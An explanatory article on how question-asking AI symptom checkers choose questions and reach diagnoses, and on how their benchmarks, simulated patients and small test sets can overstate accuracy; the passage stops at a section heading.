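# Reliability of dialogue-based AI symptom checkers: how they are tested and what the tests miss

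## How does a symptom checker that asks questions reach a diagnosis?

A dialogue-based symptom checker is a program that asks a person questions about their symptoms and returns one or more possible diagnoses. Many also offer triage, which is advice on how urgently and where to seek care. The questioning imitates the part of a consultation that doctors call history taking. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of symptom interviews by chatbot, cites older estimates that history taking alone provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. A program cannot feel an abdomen or listen to a chest, so its diagnosis depends heavily on which questions it asks and how it uses the answers.

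### The systems and the people who use them

Public apps and websites mostly work from rules or from tables of probabilities. Symptomate, a free website from the company Infermedica, uses a clinically curated knowledge base of more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms to calculate which question to ask next, as Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues explain in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (2026). The Ada app works in a similar way. Rheport, a platform for rheumatic disease, is much simpler. It gives everyone the same fixed questionnaire and adds up a weighted score, according to *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)*. Some makers disclose only that their product uses "artificial intelligence", so outsiders can judge it only by its answers.

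Academic groups have built a different kind of system, mostly since 2018, when *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Wei, Liu and colleagues) introduced a first dialogue dataset and an agent to go with it. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The program practises on stored or artificial cases because a half-trained one can't be tried on sick people.

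Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Many people use them as symptom checkers, though they were not designed mainly for that. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use for any health purpose fell from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those 65 and over. According to OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health, including medical bills and insurance claims.

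The older apps still have many users. People completed 116,890 English-language interviews on Symptomate between late January and early August 2025. About 70% of the users were female and half were aged 18 to 29. The symptoms they most often reported first were fatigue, abdominal pain and headache. In a British survey, *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 79% of participants used such tools to understand their symptoms better and 77% to judge whether they needed care, mostly before seeking medical advice.

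### The question loop

*End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a sample conversation. A parent writes that a baby vomited last night and asks why. The system asks about fever, and the parent is not sure. It then asks about loss of appetite and bloating, and the parent says yes to both. The system diagnoses children's dyspepsia, or indigestion. Vomiting is an explicit symptom here, meaning one that the patient reports at the start without being asked. Loss of appetite and bloating are implicit symptoms, which the patient reports only because the system asks.

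Behind an exchange like this, the program runs through a loop:

1. It translates the opening complaint into terms it knows, so that "can't catch my breath" becomes dyspnoea. Many apps avoid the problem by letting users pick from a menu. With free text, errors can start here: in an internal check of the chatbot version of Symptomate, about a quarter of the items that the software extracted from users' messages were wrong.
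2. It records each symptom as present, absent or unknown. A fever that the patient denies is evidence against flu, whereas a fever that nobody has asked about is no evidence at all. Xu and colleagues also keep "not sure" apart from "not mentioned".
3. It chooses the next question.
4. It adds the answer to the record and revises its view of the possible diseases.
5. It checks a stopping rule, the condition under which it quits asking. If the condition does not hold, it goes back to step 3.
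6. It gives a diagnosis, either a single disease or a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the illnesses that could explain the findings. Research systems usually choose from a closed list, a fixed set of diseases that also contains the right answer to every test case.

Steps 3 to 5 hold most of the mathematics.

### Updating, choosing and stopping: an example

Suppose a system knows only three diseases. Before any question it gives a cold a probability of 0.6, flu 0.3 and pneumonia 0.1. Its table also holds the chance that each disease causes fever: 0.1 for a cold, 0.9 for flu and 0.8 for pneumonia. (The numbers are for illustration.) Bayes' rule turns an answer into new probabilities:

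$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{answer})=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{disease})\,P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{answer})}$$

The overall chance of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.41. If the patient has a fever, the probability of flu rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| | Before asking | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.600 | 0.146 | 0.915 |
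| Flu | 0.300 | 0.659 | 0.051 |
| Pneumonia | 0.100 | 0.195 | 0.034 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.50 |

The bottom row measures uncertainty. Entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of disease $i$. It is zero when one disease is certain, and one bit when two diseases are equally likely, as with a coin toss. To decide whether fever is worth asking about, the system averages over the answers it might get: 0.41 × 1.26 + 0.59 × 0.50 = 0.81 bits. The question cuts expected entropy from about 1.30 to 0.81, an expected information gain of roughly 0.48. A symptom that all three diseases cause equally often would gain nothing. The system works out this figure for every symptom it has not yet asked about and picks the highest. Ada's engine also chooses questions by information theory, from a Bayesian network (a map of which conditions make which findings more likely),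 according to *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*.

The system can stop asking questions once the entropy falls below a threshold, say 0.6 bits. If the patient has no fever, the entropy falls to 0.50, so the system stops after one question and diagnoses a cold. If the patient has a fever, the entropy is still 1.26, so the system asks another question, perhaps about breathlessness, which a cold, flu and pneumonia cause with probability 0.05, 0.1 and 0.7. A second "yes" raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.65, with flu at 0.31 and a cold at 0.03. Pneumonia was initially the least likely disease and is now the most likely, but the entropy is still 1.10, so the system keeps asking.

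However, about one in thirty of the patients who went home after one question has pneumonia, and the system never asked them about their breathing. Entropy doesn't account for how dangerous a disease is, so doubt between a cold and pneumonia counts the same as doubt between a cold and flu. A lower threshold would catch more of these pneumonia cases but make interviews longer for everyone else.

The rule also assumes that the table is correct. Low entropy means only that the system's own numbers strongly favor one diagnosis, and if those numbers are wrong, it will stop early and be confidently mistaken. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common weakness is treating symptoms as independent. Multiplying the fever figure by the breathlessness figure assumes that, among patients with the same disease, having one symptom doesn't make the other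 more or less likely. *MedKGI* (2025), which combines a language model with a medical knowledge graph, makes the same assumption. Symptoms that tend to occur together, such as fever and chills, then count as two pieces of evidence when they may be worth little more than one.

### The interview as a sequence of decisions

A symptom checker that always picks the question with the largest immediate gain plans only one step ahead. It may never ask the first of two questions whose answers are of little use separately but together are enough for a diagnosis. Reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this problem by treating the whole interview as a sequential decision problem (technically, a Markov decision process).

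Yuan and Yu (2021), in *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis via Adaptive Alignment*, set it out compactly. The state is a list with one entry per symptom: 1 for present, −1 for absent, 0 for unknown. An action is a symptom to ask about. After each answer the agent receives a reward $r_t$, and training looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected total

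$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

as large as possible. $T$ is the maximum number of questions, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. With only 66 symptoms there are already about 3 × 10³¹ possible states, far too many to list, so a neural network has to estimate the best action. A separate classifier names the disease. Xu and colleagues instead put questions and diagnoses into one menu of actions, so that "name pneumonia" competes directly with "ask about cough".

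What such an agent learns depends on rewards that its designers set by hand. Xu and colleagues give +44 for a correct diagnosis, −22 for a wrong one, and −1 for each question that misses the symptoms recorded in the case. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a correct diagnosis is worth 66 points more than a wrong one, so a fruitless question is worth asking if it raises the chance of being right by more than 1/66, about 1.5 percentage points. In theory, this should make the agent fairly willing to keep asking questions. But the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is the same however dangerous the mistake, so the agent loses 22 points whether it calls pneumonia a cold or a cold flu.

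Yuan and Yu object that such schemes undervalue a "no", which can rule diseases out. They add a reward for the drop in entropy after each answer, as a fraction of the entropy at the start. In the example above, "no fever" would receive 0.61 and "fever" only 0.03, even though "fever" is the answer that changes the leading diagnosis. This reward therefore also undervalues some answers, because one that greatly changes the probabilities of the diagnoses receives almost nothing if the overall uncertainty stays about the same.

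Stopping rules vary just as much. Yuan and Yu learn a separate entropy threshold for each disease, reasoning that some illnesses allow more certainty than others. In *Diaformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) drop reinforcement learning and instead train a network to predict which symptoms came up in the recorded conversation, much as a language model predicts words. The system stops asking questions when it gives an "end" signal a probability above 0.9 or when no remaining symptom has a probability of at least about 0.01. Like the others, it gets its answers from a simulated patient, in this case a small program that looks up each symptom in the case and replies "not sure" if the case does not mention it.

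### What changes with a language model

An ordinary chatbot has no fixed list of symptoms or diseases, so a person can describe anything in any words and the reply can name any disease. It also has no explicit table of probabilities. If it writes that flu is 70% likely, that figure is generated text, and no one can trace it back through Bayes' rule as in the example above. Its design also doesn't require it to ask a question before it answers.

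Chatbots used as symptom checkers often don't ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people put their own health questions to two chatbots. In the conversations that participants shared, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special instructions, asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version the team had tuned to seek context. Newer models may do better. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Without the earlier version's rate, this could mean that current models ask in 6% of replies or in 60%.

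A symptom checker's accuracy depends partly on its instructions and on how long it waits before answering. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned Fitbit users to five versions of a Gemini-based agent. The four versions that were instructed to interview the user first gave more accurate lists of diagnoses than the one that let the user lead. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) identifies answering too early as the main reason models lose accuracy when the evidence arrives piece by piece.

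Several teams have responded by adding explicit probability calculations back into systems that use language models. The chatbot version of Symptomate uses a language model to read and write the messages, while the old Bayesian engine still picks the questions. In *MedClarify* (2026), a language model drafts candidate questions, and the system chooses among them using a variant of information gain. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) attaches a Bayesian network to small language models. In one example, a patient has had a cough for three weeks and has begun to bring up blood. The network puts the probability of tuberculosis at 89%, with bronchitis and pneumonia at 5% each, and the system asks about chills or fever. Without the network, the small model Llama 3 8B asks about headache.

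These probabilities can be inspected, which is an advantage, but they are not measured frequencies. Saley and colleagues had too few patient notes to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom, so they used a language model to generate the estimates. *MedKGI* bases its starting probabilities on the similarity between a disease's name and the patient's symptoms in a text model, which is a poor substitute for how common the disease is.

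### The basic measures

Four measures recur in tests of all these systems.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | Share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k on the system's list | How much harm a miss would do |
| Symptom recall | Share of the patient's recorded symptoms that the system uncovers by asking | The value of a "no", and any symptom that nobody recorded |
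| Number of questions | Average number of questions before the diagnosis | Whether they were the right questions |
| Triage accuracy | Share of cases in which the advice on urgency matches the reference | Whether the errors were needless visits or missed emergencies |

Top-k accuracy means little unless the number of possible diseases is also reported. In the three-disease example, top-3 accuracy is 100% before the system has asked anything. Average accuracy is also misleading when a condition is rare. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a condition present in 5% of records, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

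Symptom recall and the number of questions describe the interview, but a model that gathers more information does not always diagnose more accurately. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of multi-turn consultations, the model Kimi-K2.5 covered only 14% of the fields in the patient record and still had the best diagnostic accuracy, 42%. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, covered 37% of the fields and got 36% of the diagnoses right.

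Triage accuracy needs the most care, because a checker that sends everyone to a doctor never misses an emergency. Existing apps tend to send users to a doctor. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, cite studies in which apps advised a medical consultation in 85 or 86% of episodes. They calculate that if a fifth of users need a doctor and such an app catches 90% of them, it would correctly tell only 16% of the remaining users that they can look after themselves.

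## What do datasets of real consultations contain, and what can a score on them prove?

Muzhi, the dataset that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2018, contains 710 online consultations about sick children. The consultations come from the paediatric department of Baidu Muzhi, a Chinese website where parents can ask doctors questions. Wei and colleagues kept four diagnoses: infantile diarrhoea (200 cases), bronchitis (200), upper respiratory infection (160) and functional dyspepsia, a form of indigestion (150).

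### From conversation to test case

Each consultation starts with a short message from the parent. In one example, a baby has phlegm in the throat and watery diarrhoea, and the parent asks what medicine to give. The doctor asks about coughing and choking on milk, and the parent replies that the baby has no cough but sometimes brings up milk.

Three annotators, one of them with a medical background, marked every phrase that names a symptom and noted whether the child had it. Medical experts then matched each phrase to a term in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that a temperature between 37.5 and 37.7 degrees, for example, became "low-grade fever". At least two annotators worked on each record, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people reach, was 71% for the opening messages and 67% for the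 conversations. So trained readers disagreed quite often about which symptoms a written conversation reports.

The annotators found 144 different symptoms. Wei and colleagues dropped all those that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 67 (later papers count 66). This gives the program fewer symptoms to ask about. But a rare symptom can point to a serious illness, and the dataset no longer records the rare symptoms that were dropped.

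The record of a consultation contains only one diagnosis and a short list of symptoms marked yes or no. On average, 2.4 of the symptoms are explicit, meaning they come from the opening message, and 3.3 are implicit, meaning they come from the conversation. The record has no fields for the child's age, how long the symptoms have lasted or how severe they are.

Xu and colleagues later built Dxy from 527 consultations on another Chinese site, dxy.com, and set 104 of them aside for testing. It covers five diseases: allergic rhinitis, upper respiratory infection, pneumonia, hand-foot-and-mouth disease and diarrhoea. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extended Muzhi to 1,490 cases with the same four diseases. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022)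 presented IMCS-21, which also comes from the Muzhi website but keeps the full text of the conversations, about 40 messages each.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built GMD-12 from 17,000 hospital records, keeping only the 12 most frequent diseases (*"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"*). Software extracted the symptoms and three experts checked them. Because the records document visits, they contain no online conversation.

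| Dataset | Source | Cases | Diseases | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi (2018) | Paediatric consultations on Baidu Muzhi | 710 | 4 | 67 |
| Dxy (2019) | Consultations on dxy.com | 527 | 5 | 41 |
| Extended Muzhi (2020) | Paediatric consultations on Baidu Muzhi | 1,490 | 4 | 90 |
| GMD-12 (2022) | Hospital records | 2,374 | 12 | 118 |
| IMCS-21 (2022) | Paediatric consultations on Baidu Muzhi | 4,116 | 10 | 331 |

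Later papers sometimes contain errors about these datasets. *DocCHA* (2025) describes Dxy as an "open-domain" question-answering benchmark, although it covers only five diseases. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites the Dxy paper under the wrong title. Anyone comparing scores should check which dataset and version each score comes from.

### The missing-answer problem

When a system asks about a symptom that the simulated patient's record doesn't mention, the simulated patient in these tests can only answer "not sure", a rule that goes back to Wei and colleagues. For example, if a system asks whether the baby has a fever and nobody mentioned fever in the original conversation, the answer is "not sure", although a real parent could take the baby's temperature.

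The records don't answer most of the questions a symptom checker could ask. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring* that the records hold a yes or no for only 8.5% of the possible symptoms in Muzhi and 11.6% in Dxy. For a typical Muzhi patient, that is between five and six symptoms out of 66. A conversation in IMCS-21 mentions about eight symptoms out of 331, or 2.5%, so its longer list of symptoms leaves a larger share unrecorded.

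A system that asks better questions than the original doctor therefore gets no credit for them, and training pushes it towards the questions that doctor happened to ask. A plain "no" also hints at what the doctor suspected, since it means the symptom came up in the conversation, usually because the doctor thought it worth asking about. Lin and colleagues call this problem "default-answer bias". In reality, whether a child has a fever doesn't depend on whether anyone asked, but in the simulation the two are linked, and collecting more records of the same kind would not separate them.

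Their new simulated patient fills gaps in a record using answers from other records that have similar symptoms and disease. To test it, they hid the implicit symptoms of known cases and asked the simulator about them. It gave the recorded answer 62% of the time on Muzhi and 66% on Dxy, whereas the old simulator could only answer "not sure". Six doctors who questioned both versions also found the new one more natural.

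Scores changed a great deal with the new simulated patient. Wei and colleagues' basic agent had scored 65% on Muzhi. It now scored 69.7% when its training patients came from the training records alone, and 84.5% when the same simulator was used for training and testing. On Dxy, the same type of agent had scored 73.1% in Xu and colleagues' test, and now scored 88.0% and 93.2% under the same two conditions. Other settings differed too, so the simulator may not account for all of the change. But Lin and colleagues' own agent also did much worse when they went back to the old simulator.

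The higher scores are probably no closer to the truth. The new simulator has access to the disease when it fills a gap, so it probably makes each patient more typical of that disease than the real child was. When Lin and colleagues gave their system the answer to every symptom question, it diagnosed 97.2% of the Muzhi patients correctly. A classifier that Wei and colleagues gave every *recorded* symptom scored 71%. The two classifiers are different, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, much of which probably comes from the invented answers.

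The problem persists in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), where a simulated patient answers from a structured profile and says it is uncertain or doesn't know when the profile lacks the fact. Three annotators checked 265 of its replies and found that 0.75% contradicted the profile. This check catches invented answers but doesn't count a "don't know" in response to a reasonable question as an error.

### Whose diagnosis counts as correct?

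The correct answer in Muzhi is the online doctor's diagnosis. The doctor could not examine the child through the website, and the dataset contains no follow-up to show whether the diagnosis was correct. In Dxy, the website assigned the disease labels automatically. A high score on either dataset means that a system's diagnoses usually match the labels from online consultations, including any wrong labels.

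The recorded symptoms also depend on that label. A doctor who suspects bronchitis early on will ask mostly about coughing and breathing, so the record will look like bronchitis whether or not the suspicion was right.

IMCS-21 allows a rough check of its labels. Medical students read each conversation without seeing the label and wrote a report that included the disease they inferred. Chen and colleagues found the labelled disease, or its key terms, in 84.7% of these reports. The figure was 98.1% for jaundice and 65.6% for the common cold. They used a text search, so some mismatches may be differences of wording. The ten "diseases" also include fever, cough, diarrhoea and constipation, which are symptoms. A child with a cold often has a cough and a fever, so a system can lose a point for answering "cold" when the label is "cough".

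Some records contain findings that a parent could hardly have made. *BSODA* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dxy record of a 21-month-old with pneumonia, whose key implicit symptoms were difficult breathing and moist rales. Rales are crackling sounds in the lungs that doctors normally hear through a stethoscope, so the parent presumably knew of them from an earlier examination. The paper presents the case as an example of good questioning because its system asked about both findings, but a parent whose child has not yet seen a doctor couldn't answer the question about rales.

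Hospital diagnoses should be more reliable, since they can draw on examinations and tests. Liu and colleagues had three doctors rate 200 records from each of three datasets on whether the symptoms support the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 2. The hospital records, GMD-12, scored 1.65, only slightly higher than Muzhi at 1.60 and Dxy at 1.54.

For the 18,906 of its patients who were admitted to a Boston hospital, *MTDiag* uses the diagnosis at discharge, after the full work-up. However, Chouayfati and colleagues kept only patients for whom a discharge diagnosis matched one made in the emergency department, which removes many of the patients whose illness the first doctors missed. They did this to make the test fair, because the chatbot gets only the early information, but they acknowledge that it may skew the data in the chatbot's favour.

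### What the first results hid

Wei and colleagues compared their agent with two classifiers that asked no questions. The classifier given only the explicit symptoms was right in 59% of cases, and the one given every recorded symptom was right in 71%. The agent, which started with the explicit symptoms and had to ask for the rest, was right in 65%. Always naming the most common disease would be right in about 28%, so most of the achievable accuracy came from the explicit symptoms in the parent's opening message. Asking questions added 6 percentage points, about half of the 12 that the remaining symptoms could add.

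A system can score higher than the second classifier, although researchers sometimes treat that classifier as an upper limit, as Liao and colleagues do with theirs. The system of Xu and colleagues later exceeded it, scoring 73% on Muzhi. The averages don't show the large differences between diseases.

| Disease | Explicit symptoms only | All recorded symptoms | Xu and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
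| Infantile diarrhoea | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| Bronchitis | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| Upper respiratory infection | 44% | 52% | 50% |
| Functional dyspepsia | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| Overall | 59% | 71% | 73% |

The classifier recognises diarrhoea easily, presumably because parents mention it in their first message. The additional symptoms help most with bronchitis. Even with the complete record, the classifier recognises only 34% of dyspepsia cases, not far above the 25% expected from guessing at random among four diseases. If the test set has the same mix of diseases as the whole dataset, that is about ten of roughly 30 children.

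Xu and colleagues' agent beat the second classifier by two points overall but was slightly worse at recognising upper respiratory infections. Much of its lead came from the two diseases that were already easy. Liu and colleagues suggest that progress on Muzhi is slow because its diseases are so similar, citing bronchitis and infantile diarrhoea as examples. The results in the table suggest there may be another reason, since those are the two diseases that systems almost always get right.

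### How much can 142 patients show?

Muzhi's test set has 142 patients. Another 142 from the same website would have produced a somewhat different score, and the usual formula for a 95% interval estimates how different. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ patients, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{142}}\approx 0.073$$

With 142 test patients, a score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 66% to 80%. On the 104 test patients of Dxy, the margin is about eight points either way. Running more dialogues with the same patients doesn't narrow it. Wei and colleagues evaluated their agent on 5,000 simulated conversations, but each of the 142 test patients would appear in about 35 of them.

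The next table converts published scores into numbers of patients. REFUEL and GAMP are earlier systems that He and colleagues used for comparison. Xu and colleagues built KR-DS, and Liu and colleagues built BR-Agent. Some scores are averages over several runs, so the numbers of patients are rounded.

| System | Muzhi | Patients right, of 142 | Dxy | Patients right, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent (Wei and colleagues) | 65% | 92 | 73.1% | 76 |
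| REFUEL | 71.8% | 102 | 75.7% | 79 |
| KR-DS | 73% | 104 | 74.0% | 77 |
| GAMP | 73% | 104 | 76.9% | 80 |
| BSODA | 73.1% | 104 | 80.2% | 83 |
| BR-Agent | 76% | 108 | 84.6% | 88 |

The difference between 71.8% and 73.1% on Muzhi is two more children diagnosed correctly. On Dxy, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.740 for their system and 0.731 for the basic agent, a difference of one child.

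The seven-point margin is arguably too strict for comparing two systems tested on the same patients. Chance in the selection of patients affects both scores, so the difference between them is less uncertain than either score. A more generous test counts only the patients on whom one system is right and the other wrong. If the two systems were equally good, the chance that five such disagreements would all favour the same system is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. With six disagreements it falls to 3%, below the customary 5% threshold. Six patients are 4.2 points on Muzhi and 5.8 on Dxy. When each system runs once, a smaller gain cannot pass this test, whatever the total number of disagreements.

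By this standard, BR-Agent's lead of four patients on Muzhi is too small. Its lead of eight over GAMP on Dxy might be large enough, as might KR-DS's lead of twelve over the basic agent on Muzhi. That depends on how many patients the lower-scoring system got right and the higher-scoring one got wrong, which total scores don't show.

The "±" that many papers attach to their results may not address this problem. He and colleagues give BSODA's Muzhi score as 73.1 ± 0.5, where 0.5 is a 95% interval over 20 runs with different random numbers. It describes how much the score varies when the program runs again on the same patients. The margin for drawing new patients is about 15 times as large. The "±" figures also aren't comparable between papers, because Lin and colleagues report the standard deviation of five runs and Liao and colleagues report the standard error of five runs.

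Liao and colleagues report a score of 0.695 ± 0.018 for their system on the extended Muzhi set, against 0.681 ± 0.018 for the basic agent. They write that their system "significantly outperforms" the others, but the difference is about four patients out of 298. It is also smaller than the error they state, which covers only variation between reruns.

Choices that have little to do with a system's design can change its score by more than the published gains. When Xu and colleagues changed only the size of the rewards in training, their system's accuracy on Muzhi ranged from 69.7% to 73.9%. Muzhi and Dxy have no development set, a group of cases for trying out such settings before the final test. Anyone who tries several settings on the test patients and reports the best result will get a score that is too high.

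The same system can also have different scores in different papers. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists BSODA at 72.6% on Muzhi and 81.1% on Dxy, using figures from another group's tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own system scored 70.6% and 80.6%. They attribute BSODA's small advantage to the small amount of training data, which they expect to favour its type of model. That may be right, but the two-point gap on Muzhi is only three patients and may be due to chance.

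IMCS-21 is better suited to comparisons because it has a development set and 811 test patients, which give a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues found that the basic agent scored 40.8% and the best of five agents 55.6%, a difference of 120 patients, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The three agents in between scored 48.5%, 50.0% and 50.5%, which are too close to rank with any confidence even on this test. A classifier given all the recorded symptoms scored 70.6%. Measuring a single score of 73% to within one point would take about 7,600 test patients, more than ten times the number in all of Muzhi.

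### What the datasets are still good for

These records have a clear advantage over synthetic patients because the symptoms occurred together in real children. Parents mention things that turn out to be irrelevant and leave out things that matter. A system that does well only on synthetic patients, whose symptoms usually come from a table of probabilities, may never have been given such a case. The consultations also show what doctors chose to ask, which is useful for studying how they take a history, even if those questions are a poor standard for scoring a system.

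Some datasets of real consultations don't include the original wording. Muzhi contains only the coded symptoms. Xu and colleagues kept the original conversations for Dxy, but according to Liu and colleagues the released versions of such datasets leave them out for privacy reasons. IMCS-21 does include the text. The language models that Chen and colleagues tried on it in 2022 identified the exact set of symptoms in only about 37% of conversations. They were also much worse at recognising that a patient had denied a symptom than that a patient had it. Current models may well do better, but a test that starts from coded symptoms can't measure how well they identify symptoms from a conversation.

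Researchers still used some of these datasets in 2025, mostly in small samples. *DocCHA*, a system built on language models, used 100 conversations from IMCS-21 and 120 cases from Dxy, and translated the IMCS-21 conversations into English with Google Translate. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error on 100 conversations is nine percentage points. The Dxy cases all had at least three rounds of questions, so they exclude consultations that the doctor settled quickly. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, includes MedDG, a related set of more than 17,000 Chinese consultations about 12 digestive diseases. The model's task there is to write the doctor's next message, so the score doesn't measure diagnosis.

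A further difficulty is that language models may have seen public test cases during training, a concern Chouayfati and colleagues raise about medical benchmarks in general. When they chose sources for *MTDiag* in 2026, they rejected Muzhi because it is only in Chinese and Dxy because it is small and covers only five conditions. They also rejected MDDial, whose conversations come from templates. Most of the cases they did use are synthetic. They took 1.3 million artificial patients from the DDXPlus dataset and added about 68,000 real hospital patients and 415 published case reports.

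## How are synthetic patients made, and why do some give near-perfect scores?

A synthetic patient is an artificial case that a program generates from a table or database of diseases and their symptoms. Researchers use them because real consultations are scarce and leave most symptoms unrecorded. A generator can produce a million patients, each with a known disease and a yes or no for every symptom. But scores on these patients depend heavily on how the generator works. One method, by Yuan and Yu, scored 55.5% on one synthetic test and 99.2% on another.

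### The SymCat recipe

SymCat is an online disease calculator with figures from hundreds of thousands of patient records, according to *NLICE* (2024), a project that also generates patients from it. It covers 801 diseases and 474 symptoms, and for each disease it lists how often each symptom occurs. Several research groups have turned this table into patients in much the same way:

1. The program picks a disease at random, with every disease equally likely.
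2. It goes through the symptoms listed for that disease and decides at random whether the patient has each one, using the listed probability.
3. It picks one of the patient's symptoms at random as the opening complaint. The rest are implicit symptoms.

He and colleagues give the example of an abscess of the nose, for which SymCat lists cough at 73% and fever at 62%, though neither symptom has much to do with the nose. If those were the only two symptoms, 45% of the synthetic patients would have both (0.73 × 0.62) and 10% would have neither (0.27 × 0.38).

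Most groups use only part of the table. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Disease Diagnosis* (2020), by Liao and colleagues, took the ten most common diseases in each of nine medical departments and generated 30,000 patients. Yuan and Yu drew random sets of 200, 300 and 400 diseases and generated a million training patients and 100,000 test patients for each set. They also gave each patient an age and a sex.

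These patients have only three or four symptoms on average, and the system is given one of them at the start. Some diseases have only vague symptoms in the table. Yuan and Yu give the example of oesophageal cancer, which has entries such as "fatigue" and "vomiting" with low probabilities, so a patient may have just one or two symptoms that fit many diseases. The table also contains no medical tests.

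Yuan and Yu's method diagnosed 68.8% of patients correctly with 200 diseases, 60.4% with 300 and 55.5% with 400. Part of the reason for these modest scores is that the patients themselves set a ceiling. The best accuracy that any system could reach on such a test is

$$A_{\max}=\sum_{x}\max_{d}\,P(d)\,P(x\mid d)$$

where $x$ runs over every possible combination of symptoms and $d$ over the diseases. For each combination, a system can do no better than name the disease that most often produces it, and it will be wrong about everyone who has the same symptoms from another cause. Suppose there are two equally common diseases, and each leaves 30% of its patients with fatigue and nothing else. A perfect system would still misdiagnose 15% of all patients. Further questions wouldn't help, because the answer to every one of them is "no".

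Published results suggest that systems are reaching this kind of limit. When Yuan and Yu made their agent ask nearly 12 questions instead of nine, its accuracy on the 200-disease set rose by only about one point. Another system, described in *Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (He and Chen, 2022), ranked the right disease first for 59.0% of patients in a 200-disease test and in its top five for 92.5%. It could usually narrow the options down to a few similar diseases but then had trouble telling them apart.

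With 100,000 test patients, the margin of error from chance is only about 0.3 percentage points, compared with seven points for the 142 real children in Muzhi. But scores for the same system still vary between papers. For the older system REFUEL, He and colleagues report 53.8% on 200 SymCat diseases and 43.0% on 400, whereas Yuan and Yu report 60.0% and 33.8%. The two groups probably selected different diseases, and Yuan and Yu had to rebuild REFUEL from its published description. The gaps of about six and nine points are far larger than the margin of error, and adding more patients wouldn't remove the differences in method behind them.

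### What independent symptoms leave out

In step 2, the program decides on each symptom separately, so symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease:

$$P(x\mid d)=\prod_s P(x_s\mid d)$$

In real illnesses, symptoms rarely occur independently of each other. Suppose a disease causes a cough in half of patients and a fever in half. The generator will give both symptoms to 25% of patients and neither to another 25%. Among real patients, severe cases might bring both and mild cases neither, so that 45% have both and 45% have neither. The table would be the same in either case, because it lists only how common each symptom is on its own.

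Many diagnostic programs make the same assumption, which is a weakness on real patients but correct on synthetic ones. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(d\mid x)=\log P(d)+\sum_s \log P(x_s\mid d)+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every disease. Each finding adds a fixed number of points to each disease, whatever else the patient has, and the disease with the most points wins. So for these patients, a simple points system with the right numbers is the best possible diagnostician. A program that can't recognise combinations of symptoms loses nothing on this test, though it might do badly in a clinic.

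The people who build these datasets know about the problem. *NLICE* assumes that age, gender and race are independent among people with the same condition, and calls this a departure from practice but a reasonable approximation given the available data. He et al. write that synthetic datasets often inflate performance because generators make very simple assumptions about how symptoms relate to diseases and to each other.

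Independence makes the patients easy to learn, so a system can get close to the highest score the table allows. The test can still be hard, as the SymCat scores show, but some tables allow much higher scores than SymCat does.

### Rare diseases, synthetic and real

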